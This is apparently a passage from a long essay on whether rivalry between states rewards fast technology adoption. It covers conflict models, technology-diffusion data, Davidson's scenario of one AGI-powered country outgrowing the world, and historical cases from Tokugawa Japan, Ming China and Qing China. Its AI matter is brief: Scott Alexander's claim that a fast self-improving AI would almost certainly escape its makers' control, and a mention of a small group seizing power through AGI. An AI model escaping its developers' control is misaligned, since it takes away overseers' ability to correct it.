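Hoffman and Turchin each describe a setting in which rivalry improved technology, but the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica doubt that this is the usual result. Their paper *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (2013) models societies that take land from one another, with the more powerful state more likely to win. Officials in the model build up the state's power mainly because it helps them collect taxes, and institutions such as courts and appeals limit how freely they can use it. The institutions that maximise state power are harsher than those that maximise people's welfare, except where state power is especially useful for providing public goods. Conflict therefore tends to spread heavy taxation, and whatever else strengthens the state, even if output and welfare fall.

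Conflict in this model also tends to end in hegemony, where one state rules a whole region. Levine and Modica calculated that a single state ruled China for about 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, with five interruptions. The figures were 87 percent for ancient Egypt and 84 percent for Persia, over shorter periods. India and post-Roman Europe were the large exceptions. Levine and Modica attribute both to outsiders who could intervene in a region but were hard to conquer in return. England, for example, could send armies across the Channel to support the weaker side in continental wars.

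India remained a puzzle because it had competing states but little innovation. Levine and Modica (2022) tried to explain this in *Survival of the Weakest* by distinguishing two kinds of society. In an extractive society, a military elite holds more power and takes a large payment from merchants and other commercial groups. In an inclusive society, the commercial elite holds more power and pays much less. Let the extractive payment be 1 and the inclusive payment be τ, between 0 and 1.

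An extractive society's military elite gains a further payment of 1 by conquering its neighbour, while an inclusive society's commercial elite gains nothing from conquest because the proceeds go to its soldiers. Extractive societies therefore start more wars, and when one borders an inclusive society, the extractive society is more likely to end up ruling both. This can happen even if it is no better at fighting, and inclusive societies may even win most of the battles because they are usually defending.

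This would seem to doom inclusive societies, but two of them can coexist for a long time. Neither commercial elite wants to attack. If one society does conquer the other, the conquered merchants have good reason to rebel because they now pay 1 instead of τ, while the merchants in the conquering society have no reason to hold on. The danger comes from military elites, and how well a society resists them depends on its walls. In the model, the chance that an attack or a rebellion succeeds is:

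outsiders' effect + α × [attacker's effort − (1 − φ) × defender's effort − φ]

Strong outsiders make attacks on an independent neighbour less likely to succeed and rebellions against a hegemon more likely to. The strength of fixed fortifications is φ, which runs from 0 to 1, and α measures how much effort matters. If φ is 1, the defender's effort drops out of the formula, because an excellent wall protects a garrison about as well whether or not it fights hard. When cannons can knock down walls, φ is low and the defender's effort matters. Merchants who would lose 1 − τ if conquered then have a reason to fight, and their effort can affect the result.

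An inclusive balance of power lasts if outsiders are strong enough, τ is below about 0.38, and

φ < 1 − √[τ(1 − τ)/(1 − 2τ)]

If inclusive institutions take a tenth of what extractive ones take, φ has to be below about 0.66, and if they take three tenths, below about 0.28. Mildly inclusive societies don't last, because their merchants have too little to defend. In this model, strong walls favour a balance of power between extractive societies. When outsiders are weak, an extractive hegemony prevails however strong the walls are.

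Levine and Modica compared these predictions with fifteen periods in the history of India, China and Europe, and the predictions matched fourteen. The exception was China under the Sui and Tang dynasties, where the theory predicted competing extractive states but there was a hegemony. Only two periods had an inclusive balance of power: Song China, which shared the region with a northern rival between 960 and 1279, and Europe from 1293 to 1607. Both had strong outsiders and effective siege weapons. In their account, the Chinese case ended because the Mongols left Mongolia in large numbers to rule the lands they had conquered, so China no longer had strong outsiders on its border. India had strong outsiders for most of its history but got good siege weapons late, so its rival states stayed extractive and produced little innovation.

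A score of fourteen out of fifteen is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two economists classified the periods themselves and some classifications required considerable judgement. For example, in 2013 they estimated that Mongolia had less than half a percent of China's population and treated its influence as small, but in 2022 they rated China's outsiders as strong from 221 to 1279. When they tried less favourable assumptions about outsiders in China and India, the matches fell to twelve. The theory of inclusive societies also rests on two cases, which is very few for a general pattern.

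The connection to innovation is weaker still. Levine and Modica derive which institutions survive, but they borrow the idea that competition between inclusive societies produces more inventions from other scholars. They rated three of the fifteen periods as technologically progressive: the two inclusive balances of power and Han China, an extractive hegemony. They also say that their model stops applying in the sixteenth century, when European states could attack distant regions from safe bases at home.

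Even so, the model shows a gap in premise 2. Military competition favours whatever helps a state win and hold land, and new technology is only part of that. An extractive state can conquer a more inventive neighbour because its rulers gain more from war, and afterwards they may have little reason to encourage inventors. Fast adoption spreads through conflict when the technology strengthens the state and rivals are close enough in power for the difference to matter.

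A hegemon can also end the pressure altogether. Once no neighbour can threaten it, its government can refuse a technology without fearing invasion, and it may do so to protect an established industry as easily as to protect the public. This relief can last a long time. By the 2013 figures, China's five interruptions averaged about 125 years each, or 625 years in total. But the relief lasts only while no stronger power can reach the region, and China's unified dynasties lost that protection when European navies arrived.

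Inclusive societies can last in the model, which gives advocates of caution limited encouragement. The more aggressive competitor does not always take over, provided that outsiders prevent hegemony and defenders' efforts can affect the outcome. But inclusive societies are supposed to be the inventive ones, and nothing in the model makes them careful. A cautious society would have to give its citizens something worth defending and also keep up with its neighbours' weapons.

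### Does selection explain too much?

Explanations of this kind can seem to fit any outcome, because war can be said to select for aggression when a warlike state wins and for wealth when a trading state wins. Bagg (2017) develops this criticism in *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* He accepts for the sake of argument that every important social practice survives because selection favoured it, but argues that knowing this seldom helps explain a particular practice.

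Biologists studying an animal can usually look for a few pressures, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting mates. A society faces far more pressures, which often conflict. Bagg notes that economic opportunity under capitalism may attract migrants to the United States, while the rejection of Western capitalism may attract recruits to the Islamic State. Either feature could count as an adaptation that helps a group to grow. Social scientists can rarely run experiments to find out which pressure mattered most. Where the answer is clear, they usually knew it without evolutionary theory, as historians knew that skill on horseback helped the Mongols to conquer much of Asia.

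Hoffman and Turchin both explain why European states developed better guns, but Hoffman's explanation relies on a culture of glory and Turchin's does not. European conquest fits both explanations, so it can't settle which is right. The theory that China stayed unified for so long because outsiders were weak is also hard to test, because China and Europe differed in many other ways, including the role of the Catholic Church.

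The best reply is that researchers can name the selective pressure in advance and predict what else should be true if it is operating. Military competition suits this approach better than most social pressures. Bagg himself includes coercive capacity among the few pressures that are always present, though he doubts that it always matters much, especially in modern times. If fear of foreign rivals drives adoption, then the concentration of power should matter less for technologies that don't help in a conflict. Milner and Solstad judged televisions and cash machines to be the least useful in a conflict of their twenty technologies and repeated the analysis without them. As their theory predicted, the estimated effect of concentration grew, in this case by about 20 percent.

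The result could have gone the other way, so it answers the objection that selection can explain any outcome. The test is modest, since televisions and cash machines also spread late in the period, which may be why they differ from railways. It also examines only the pressure to adopt. To test whether faster adoption gives countries an advantage, researchers would have to follow individual countries and see whether slow adopters lost territory, independence or relative power more often than fast adopters with similar populations, resources and neighbours.

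## Imitation, catching up and the inheritance of advances

The argument's third premise is that advances spread by imitation and outlive the societies that made them. Easy copying also helps a cautious society that waits for others to test a technology. How much that society loses while it waits depends on how long copying takes and how fast the leader is moving.

### How long technologies take to spread

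In economics, the adoption lag is the time between a technology's first use anywhere and its use in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated this lag for fifteen technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Records seldom give the year a technology arrived in a country, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the curve of the technology's use there over time. Soon after a technology arrives, each improved version adds a lot to what people can do with it, so the curve climbs steeply before flattening later. If a country's curve is still steep when its neighbours' curves have flattened, the country probably started using the technology later.

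In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that differences in when countries adopted technologies accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between them. Japan sharply cut its adoption lags relative to other industrial countries during its rapid development before the Second World War, and the East Asian "Tigers" did the same after the war.

A country can also adopt a technology early but use very little of it. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) separated the timing of adoption from the intensity of use for 25 technologies in 139 countries. On a graph of telephone lines relative to national income, for example, a late start moves a country's curve to the right and sparse use moves it down. Over two centuries, differences in adoption dates narrowed while differences in intensity of use widened.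 Countries outside the West used the average technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western countries did.

In 1820 the average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of trends in technology adoption into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about 75 percent of the increase in this gap. The later arrival of technologies outside the West accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, while the divergence in the twentieth was accounted for by how little those technologies were used there after they arrived.

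How a cautious society restricts a technology therefore matters. Banning it for ten years and then adopting it fully delays its use, while allowing it immediately but making every use slow and expensive may keep use sparse for as long as the rules last. In recent history, sparse use seems to have been a bigger problem than a late start.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the data to 31 technologies. The average lag was 41 years, but it had fallen greatly over time. Steamships and motor ships took 119 years to reach the average country in the sample, telephones 51, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks 2. Lags also fell faster in developing economies than in advanced ones.

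Fink and his co-authors found that the gap in intensity of use had begun to close too, at least for mobile networks introduced since 1990. By their measure, developing economies used 4G about 35 percent more intensively than advanced ones. This probably overstates the change, because the data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. The average adoption lag also leaves out countries that still lack a technology, so lags for recent technologies look shorter than they will once the last countries adopt them.

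Older technologies have the opposite problem. Solar power has an average lag of 56 years because the count starts with a silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, when hardly anyone could afford to generate electricity that way. Even the leading countries waited decades. A cautious society loses the time between the leader's adoption and its own, which can be much shorter than the time since invention.

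These gaps tend to close. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by about 4 percent a year, a rate that halves a gap in about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for earlier ones. They also found that countries' rankings were very similar from one technology to the next, which suggests that poverty, weak infrastructure or a shortage of skills held back the late adopters more than deliberate caution did. A rich country that chose to wait could probably catch up faster than these averages imply, though few countries in the data made that choice.

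### What a fixed lag costs

Suppose that a cautious society follows exactly the same path as the leader, L years behind. If the leader's output grows at a steady rate g, then:

cautious society's output ÷ leader's output = 1 / (1 + g)^L

If two societies both grow at 3 percent a year, one that is 20 years behind has about 55 percent of the leader's output, and it still has about 55 percent a century later. In Comin and Hobijn's growth model, a constant lag likewise lowers a country's productivity by a constant proportion without slowing its growth. A permanent delay therefore reduces a cautious society's relative power by a fixed share, whereas growing more slowly than its rivals would reduce it further every year.

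The size of the loss depends heavily on the growth rate. The table gives the cautious society's output as a share of the leader's.

| Leader's annual growth | 1 year behind | 5 years behind | 20 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97% | 86% | 55% |
| 10% | 91% | 62% | 15% |
| 30% | 77% | 27% | 0.5% |

A society with 86 percent of its rival's output can probably defend itself, but one with 15 percent would need allies, good geography or nuclear weapons.

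But steady growth can't last forever. At 3 percent a year, output would multiply about seven trillion times in a thousand years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that physical limits must eventually end growth, so faster progress now mostly changes when a civilisation reaches its final level. If that is right, a society 20 years behind the leader reaches the same level 20 years later. The lag would have permanent consequences only if the leader used those 20 years to do something its rivals could not undo, such as conquering them.

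Growth could also speed up for a long time before it stops. In the simplest model of accelerating growth, output rises so steeply that it would become infinite on some future date. No real economy could follow that curve to the end, but it might follow it for a while. During that time, a society that stays 20 years behind the leader would fall further behind in power, because its output would be a shrinking fraction of the leader's. If the leader is R years from that date, the fraction is R / (R + 20). That is 83 percent when R is 100, 50 percent when R is 20, 20 percent when R is 5, and about 5 percent when R is 1.

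The same delay could therefore be a modest, temporary or fatal handicap. Growth in the leading countries has been roughly steady since the industrial revolution, so "modest" best describes the past. The argument for speed is much stronger if growth is about to accelerate.

### The advantages of coming late

Copying can also be cheaper than inventing, because the latecomer benefits from the leader's research without paying for the failures. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron introduced the idea of "advantages of backwardness" in 1952. As Wolff (2014) explains it in *Long-Term Record among the Advanced Industrial Countries*, technical knowledge spreads from leading economies to those behind them, and this accounts for much of their catching up.

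Gerschenkron (1962) argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* that latecomers developed differently from their predecessors, and he accepted only "in some broad sense" that nineteenth-century Germany followed the road England had taken earlier. Latecomers could start with the newest machinery and build large factories immediately, but this required a great deal of capital at once and powerful institutions to supply it. In his account, investment banks supplied much of the capital in Germany, and the state did so in Russia.

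Latecomers can sometimes skip a stage. Many developing countries never built extensive landline networks and went straight to mobile phones. A cautious society could likewise skip a dangerous stage by waiting until someone has developed a safer version.

Thalidomide shows how this can work. West German pharmacies began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence of safety. While the company was gathering it, doctors abroad found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with these defects, but very few in the United States. In 1998 the agency approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy, with strict measures to prevent its use during pregnancy. American regulators had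 learned of the danger mostly from harm to patients in other countries, though American patients got the drug's benefit decades late.

The case also shows the limits of waiting. Someone else has to go first, so it can't work for every country at once. The harm has to appear during the delay, and it has to stay with the people who took the risk. Waiting would not have protected Americans from a harm that spread between countries, such as a contagious disease.

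In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues against treating technology as a contest, because advances are easy to copy. Edison, Ford and Gates grew rich from electricity, cars and computers, but he says the overall balance of power did not change, and all developed countries now have all three technologies. If AI is only as important as electricity, he argues, a country that falls behind can steal the technology and catch up.

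Alexander makes exceptions for some military technologies and for one kind of AI. A country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas a country without the best stealth bomber still has slightly worse bombers. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only if it began improving itself so quickly that a six-month lead became a lead of centuries overnight. Alexander thinks such an AI would almost certainly escape its makers' control, because they would have no chance to correct it at each stage. If he is right, carelessness would be most dangerous when winning matters most.

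Alexander's historical examples are weaker than they look, because "all developed countries" leaves out the countries that fell behind. Comin and Mestieri's data include those countries, whose incomes fell further behind those of rich countries for most of two centuries. Alexander makes a good case that a rich country a few years behind in electricity lost little, but that doesn't show that a country fifty years behind lost little, especially if its neighbours were better armed.

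### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, goes further than Alexander in separating invention from power. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains most from a technological revolution by spreading new technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have many uses and keep improving. A country that adopts one widely becomes more productive in most industries at once.

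The rival theory is that power goes to the country that dominates a few leading industries. Ding's main evidence against it is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemistry but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes the American rise to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many industries. His other important case is Japan, which dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many people expected it to overtake the United States, but computers spread more widely through the American economy and Japan never caught up.

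In his view, the spread of a technology depends mainly on a broad supply of people with ordinary engineering skills. Britain's mechanics' institutes gave evening lectures during the first industrial revolution, and American universities created computer science degrees in the twentieth century. Both trained large numbers of people to adapt machines to local needs, which a few brilliant inventors could not have done alone.

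Five scholars discussed the book in a published exchange, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted its practical value, since people often learn which technologies are general-purpose only after those technologies have spread. He also thought Ding had left out politics. Widespread adoption creates losers as well as winners, and politicians may not support a policy whose benefits take decades to appear.

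Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted a clearer account of which institutions help a technology spread, one that identifies them in advance rather than inferring them from success. They pointed out that governments sometimes block adoption on purpose, citing American efforts to hold back renewable energy. The historian Victor Seow added that power also depends on upkeep, because a country gains little from equipment it can't maintain.

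David Kang challenged the Japanese case, arguing that however well Japan used computers, it was never likely to match the American economy with a much smaller population. He also blamed its leaders' failure to make economic reforms for growth of only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding replied that Japan had been a serious challenger. In the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level and its total output 71 percent, while China's total output is now around 65 percent. Those figures rebut the claim that Japan was never close, but they can't show that slow adoption of computers stopped it from catching up.

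If Ding is broadly right, a cautious society can let others invent without falling behind, as long as it isn't slow at the work that follows, such as training engineers, building infrastructure and putting the technology to ordinary use. This fits the finding that sparse use has set countries back more than late arrival, and it favours concentrating caution on a few dangerous uses. A two-year review matters little if the benefits take thirty years to arrive, provided that the country trains people in the meantime.

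### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

All of this assumes that latecomers can keep copying. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought considers how a leader might prevent it. He imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. An economy could then turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output, and growth might accelerate. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect this.

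His starting model is the accelerating curve described above, with each country's growth rate proportional to its output. A smaller country is further back on the same curve. If the leader starts out growing 3 percent a year and a country half its size grows 1.5 percent, the leader would reach infinite growth after about 33 years and the smaller country after about 67, so the smaller country's share of world output shrinks towards nothing.

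Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely behave like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies already have more than half, and Davidson thinks AI could bring the United States above half without them. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent.

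The leader would also lose some of its trade. No country can make advanced computer chips alone, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Davidson considers a case where ending trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year it would recover quickly.

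Copying is the objection he takes most seriously. A leader has to discover things from scratch, while others can buy its products and take them apart. The leader's companies would also want to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. An American AI system might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, and the robots would then be in Germany. For the leader to outgrow the world, its government would have to keep blocking many profitable sales.

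Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a "concerted and well-coordinated effort" to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try. Members of an alliance might worry about the precedent, since 51 percent of the winners could later do the same to the other 49 percent. But a shared ideology might hold them together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

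One critic replied that Davidson had overestimated how fast others could copy. If AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, human engineers abroad would still need months or years to take a product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would get harder too, because no human employee would know the secrets. Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, and that a copier has the advantage of starting with clues. The critic pointed out that this would be true only if the copier's AI were nearly as good as the leader's.

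The formula for a fixed lag shows what they disagree about. When progress is a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress means 3 percent growth a year, the follower has about 23 percent of the leader's output. Davidson accepted that a country using AI six months out of date might be too slow to catch up while progress was at its fastest. But he thought companies such as ASML could demand a large share of the gains in return for their cooperation, and that governments could tax whatever the leader's companies made on their territory.

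A cautious society's prospects in this scenario depend on whether, and for how long, the leader still needs other countries' factories and expertise. Both sides of the exchange are guessing about an economy that nobody has seen. For now, the evidence on AI mostly shows rapid copying. By Raschka's comparison, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models in December 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was wider, at six to seven months.

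Even a country that had done no AI research could therefore download a model that is only months out of date. At 3 percent growth, a three-month lag across a whole economy would reduce output by less than 1 percent. If growth were a hundred times faster, the same lag would reduce it by about half. A short lag is therefore reassuring only as long as progress doesn't become dramatically faster. The developers of open models are also racing to keep up, and if they slowed down as well, everyone who relies on their models would fall further behind.

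In January 2026, the White House Council of Economic Advisers took up a more modest version of Davidson's question. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considers whether AI could repeat the nineteenth-century split between industrial countries and the rest. It sets AGI aside and looks at investment, performance and use. It notes that the gap has been closing for the past 25 years because many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones.

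American dominance is clearest in investment. Private companies in the United States invested $109 billion in AI in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China, though these figures leave out China's large public spending. The United States also had about 74 percent of the AI computing power recorded in a May 2025 dataset, which covers at most a fifth of the world's total.

The gaps in performance and use are much smaller. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200, and Microsoft estimated that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by 11 months. Americans made only 19 percent of visits to ChatGPT. Middle-income countries accounted for half of worldwide use in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent, partly because many people there lack electricity.

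The council presents these figures in support of the Trump administration's programme of rapid construction and deregulation. It estimates that deregulation across the economy could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades. It cites Aghion and colleagues' study of French labour rules as evidence that regulation harms innovation, but that study found a loss of only about 0.1 points. Even at the council's upper figure, a country that kept its rules would after twenty years have about 85 percent of the output it could have had, a serious loss but much smaller than the collapse in relative power that Davidson describes.

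The poorest countries seem most at risk of a new divergence because they lack the means to use AI. A rich and cautious country already has electricity, engineers and money, but it could still fall behind if it failed to use them or if the leader stopped selling its technology.

### What survives when a society falters

Copying also determines what happens to a society's inventions after its decline. The historian Donald Cardwell observed in the 1970s that no nation has stayed highly inventive for more than a historically short period. Joel Mokyr, another historian, named this Cardwell's law and attributed it mainly to people who grow rich from existing techniques and gain the power to block new ones. In his account, Europe as a whole kept advancing because it was divided, so another country could take over when the leader stagnated.

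Calling this pattern a "law" overstates the evidence, since there are few cases and no agreed definition of a short period. If it holds even roughly, a cautious society only has to survive until the faster leader slows down, rather than match its pace forever. But the cautious society's own rules could bring on the same decline, because established companies often find safety regulations useful for keeping out competitors. The next leader may also well be another fast society that copied the first.

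*Why safety is not safe*, a 2009 essay posted under the name RWallace, treats this kind of succession as humanity's main protection. RWallace argues that slow stagnation has done more damage than war or plague, citing classical Mediterranean civilisation and the end of China's great ocean voyages. Progress survived each time, in this account, because "when one nation, one civilization, faltered, another picked up the torch".

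RWallace fears that globalisation will leave no outside civilisation to take over if one fails, and proposes developing technology as fast as possible and settling other planets so that others would survive. One commenter replied that the choice depends on how likely stagnation is compared with a technological catastrophe, and that people should investigate both before taking sides.

RWallace's history supports variety more than speed. In the essay's account, political disunity saved Europe. In a world with both cautious and fast-developing societies, either kind can take over if the other fails. If every country copied the fastest, all of them would be exposed to the same mistakes. A single set of worldwide restrictions would carry a similar risk if they turned out to be wrong.

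Decline in one society can be followed by improvement elsewhere. Another commenter, drawing on the writer Robert Wright, pointed out that during the so-called Dark Ages European farmers gained better harnesses and ploughs, as well as nailed horseshoes, and water wheels spread much more widely. Others debated whether people could rebuild after a worldwide collapse. Miners have already taken most of the ore near the surface, but the ruins would contain much refined metal.

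The typical lags of the past two centuries help explain how advances could give their makers power and still outlive them. A delay of 45 years is short compared with the life of most civilisations, so others had time to copy an invention before its makers declined. It is also long enough to matter in a rivalry, because at 2 percent annual growth a country 45 years behind the leader has about 41 percent of the leader's output. Lags of a few years make inheritance more certain, but they weaken premise 2 because waiting puts a country at less of a disadvantage.

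Secrecy makes advances harder to copy and inherit. The Byzantine navy burned enemy ships with Greek fire, a liquid it sprayed through tubes, and emperors guarded the recipe as a state secret. Rivals developed their own incendiary weapons, but the Byzantine method was lost, and historians still don't know exactly what the liquid contained.

Knowledge can also disappear while the society that produced it is thriving. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the United States had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a secret material in one of its nuclear warheads. Officials had kept few records when it was made in the 1980s, and almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Engineers took years to produce it again. They succeeded because they still had the necessary science, money and industry, which the successors of a ruined society might lack.

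A leader that followed Davidson's plan would face the same danger on a larger scale. By keeping its technology from everyone else, it would gain relative power while it lasted, but if it collapsed, fewer people elsewhere would know how its machines worked.

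## Societies that restricted technology

Few rich countries in the data on technology adoption chose to wait, so the best-known examples of deliberate restraint are older or more unusual. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns supposedly gave up guns. Ming China stopped sending large fleets across the Indian Ocean, and Qing China bought a working railway and dismantled it. The Amish of North America still travel by horse and buggy. The lessons of each case depend on what people actually restricted and why, how easily rivals could reach them, and whether something other than the restriction explains what happened next.

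### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

By the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, in the middle of a long civil war. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years, and by the 1590s gunners made up about 30 percent of the army Japan sent to invade Korea. The Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1600 and soon took the title of shogun, or military ruler, which it held for more than 260 years.

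Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that the Japanese stopped using guns and returned to the sword for over 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock". People on both sides of the American gun debate still repeat the story.

*Giving Up the Gun* (Enomoto, 2018), a paper that borrows Perrin's title, explains that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's claim since the 1980s. An order of 1588 told villagers to surrender their swords, bows, spears and guns. But its next article mentioned only swords, and officials mostly collected blades, because the aim was to distinguish warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept their guns for hunting and for protecting crops from boar and deer. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the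 local warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836.

However, villagers and their lords seldom shot at each other. A 1610 order threatened to wipe out any village whose people used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding that neither would use guns against the other, so protesters fired theirs only as signals. Villages controlled their own guns day to day, and one refused to renew a man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish. Japan is therefore a better example of careful governance than the one Perrin thought he had found, because people kept guns for peaceful uses and largely stopped using them to kill each other.

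*Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026) describes how the shoguns restricted gun-making. In 1607 they tried to concentrate production in Nagahama, where they later paid gunsmiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so that the gunsmiths wouldn't look for unauthorised customers. In Sakai, another gun-making centre, output fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year around 1700. Officials also confiscated guns. In the Kishu domain, they took about 8,000 and licensed about 7,000. Even so, between 150,000 and 200,000 guns probably remained in circulation across the country.

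Historians disagree about whether policy or peace caused the decline. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (2021), a blog essay sympathetic to Perrin, quotes the historian Alexander Astroth, who thinks the shogunate ended gun-making and innovation deliberately. The timing supports Astroth on gun-making, since output fell most sharply in two periods when the government tightened its rules. Villagers who couldn't get licensed guns also bought hidden ones. Peace seems a better explanation for the lack of innovation. The Japanese had known since 1643 about flintlocks, which use a spark instead of a burning cord, but these remained only diplomatic gifts and objects of study. If Hoffman is right that rulers improve their guns only when they fight often, Japan would have stopped improving them even without restrictions.

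The shoguns could maintain this policy because no foreign power attacked Japan. After its failed invasions of Korea, Japan fought no foreign war until the nineteenth century. The rivals the shoguns feared were their own regional lords, and the policy worked against them for more than two centuries. In 1853 Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of American warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. The shogunate needed the lords to rearm to resist foreign powers, but rearmed lords might overthrow it. It let them rearm, and in 1868 an alliance led by two of the strongest domains overthrew it.

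Gun control can explain only part of Japan's military weakness when Perry arrived. His advantage came from steam engines, heavy artillery and the industry behind them, and a freer market in muskets would not have given Japan any of these. The shogunate had also banned large ocean-going ships and cut most foreign contacts, which probably did more to keep the country behind.

### The end of the Ming voyages

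Between 1405 and 1433 the admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions for the Ming emperors to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The first carried about 27,000 men. The fleets took envoys and gifts to foreign rulers, along with enough soldiers to persuade them to acknowledge the emperor. The government sent no more expeditions after 1433, and in 1498 Vasco da Gama reached India by sea from Portugal. Many works, including RWallace's essay on stagnation, treat the end of the Ming voyages as a civilisation rejecting progress.

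The decision to end the voyages looks much more like a budget cut than a response to a belief that ocean-going ships were dangerous. The voyages were expensive, and their main patron, the Yongle emperor, had died in 1424. Civil officials resented the court eunuchs, including Zheng He, who ran them. Yongle had also moved the capital to Beijing, close to the Mongols, who captured one of his successors in 1449. After the Grand Canal reopened, the government no longer needed to send grain north by sea, so it had less use for large ships.

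The Ming restriction on seafaring was a ban on private overseas trade that began in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He's first voyage. The government wanted to curb piracy and keep foreign trade under its control. Merchants evaded the ban, smuggling grew, and in 1567 officials legalised much of the trade. China lost its largest ships and the experience of organising expeditions like Zheng He's, but Chinese sailors kept visiting South-East Asia throughout.

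Ending the voyages also did China no quick military harm. China had no serious naval rival in 1433, and Ming fleets defeated Portuguese ships near Guangzhou in 1521 and 1522. The dynasty fell in 1644 to domestic rebels, and the Manchus who replaced it came overland. By the time British warships attacked in 1839, four centuries had passed since the last voyage, far too long to confidently blame the attack on the decision to stop. Continued visits by imperial envoys might never have led to better guns or steam engines.

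The case is more useful as support for Mokyr's point about political division. The Chinese voyages ended when one court changed its mind, whereas Columbus could take his proposal to Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down.

### Railways in Qing China

China's first working railway ran for nine miles between Shanghai and Woosung. The British firm Jardine, Matheson & Co. built it without permission on land that officials believed had been bought for a road. *Confucian Patriotism and the Destruction of the Woosung Railway, 1877* (Pong, 1973) traces the dispute through British and Chinese records. The company tested its trains in February 1876, and Shanghai's chief Chinese official protested within a week. When a British diplomat asked what would have happened if the company had applied properly, an official at the Chinese foreign office replied that permission would of course have been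 refused.

The line opened that summer and became a fad among day-trippers. The company said half its shareholders were Chinese. In October 1876 the government agreed to buy the railway, and a month later the two sides agreed on fences or ditches along the track, with crossings for people and animals. The government took control a year after the purchase agreement and immediately closed the line. Shen Baozhen, the governor-general responsible, had the track taken up and shipped to Taiwan, where the rails rusted.

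Shen was a reformer. A coal mine he had opened in Taiwan already had a mechanised tramway, and he approved a plan to rebuild the Woosung line on the island. According to Pong, he had no basic objection to railways that the Chinese controlled. He refused to accept a foreign company building one on Chinese soil without asking.

Other officials had broader objections, which they had discussed in a major debate in 1866 and 1867. They said that railways would help foreign armies advance, disturb feng shui (the harmony of the landscape and its spiritual forces), and destroy ordinary people's livelihoods. They also said that both officials and peasants opposed railways. Historians long dismissed these reasons as excuses, partly because officials had started offering different ones after noticing that foreigners were unimpressed.

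The military objection was worth taking seriously. In 1900 Russia sent an army into Manchuria, saying in part that it needed to protect a railway it was building there. The fear for livelihoods was also reasonable, since boatmen and carters stood to lose work. The Woosung line's popularity suggests that the public was less hostile than officials claimed, although excursions from Shanghai are weak evidence of opinion in the countryside.

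Two later works emphasise other causes. *Eisenbahn/Kultur* (2004), a volume on railway history, describes a court in Beijing that tolerated modern projects in the provinces but stayed hostile to railways until the 1890s. *Merchants, Mandarins, and the Railway* (2015) blames the government's failure to raise money for expensive projects. These explanations are compatible, since anger at the foreign company explains why the line left Shanghai and lack of money explains why nobody rebuilt it in Taiwan. But if money was the main obstacle, the delay in building railways was only partly a choice.

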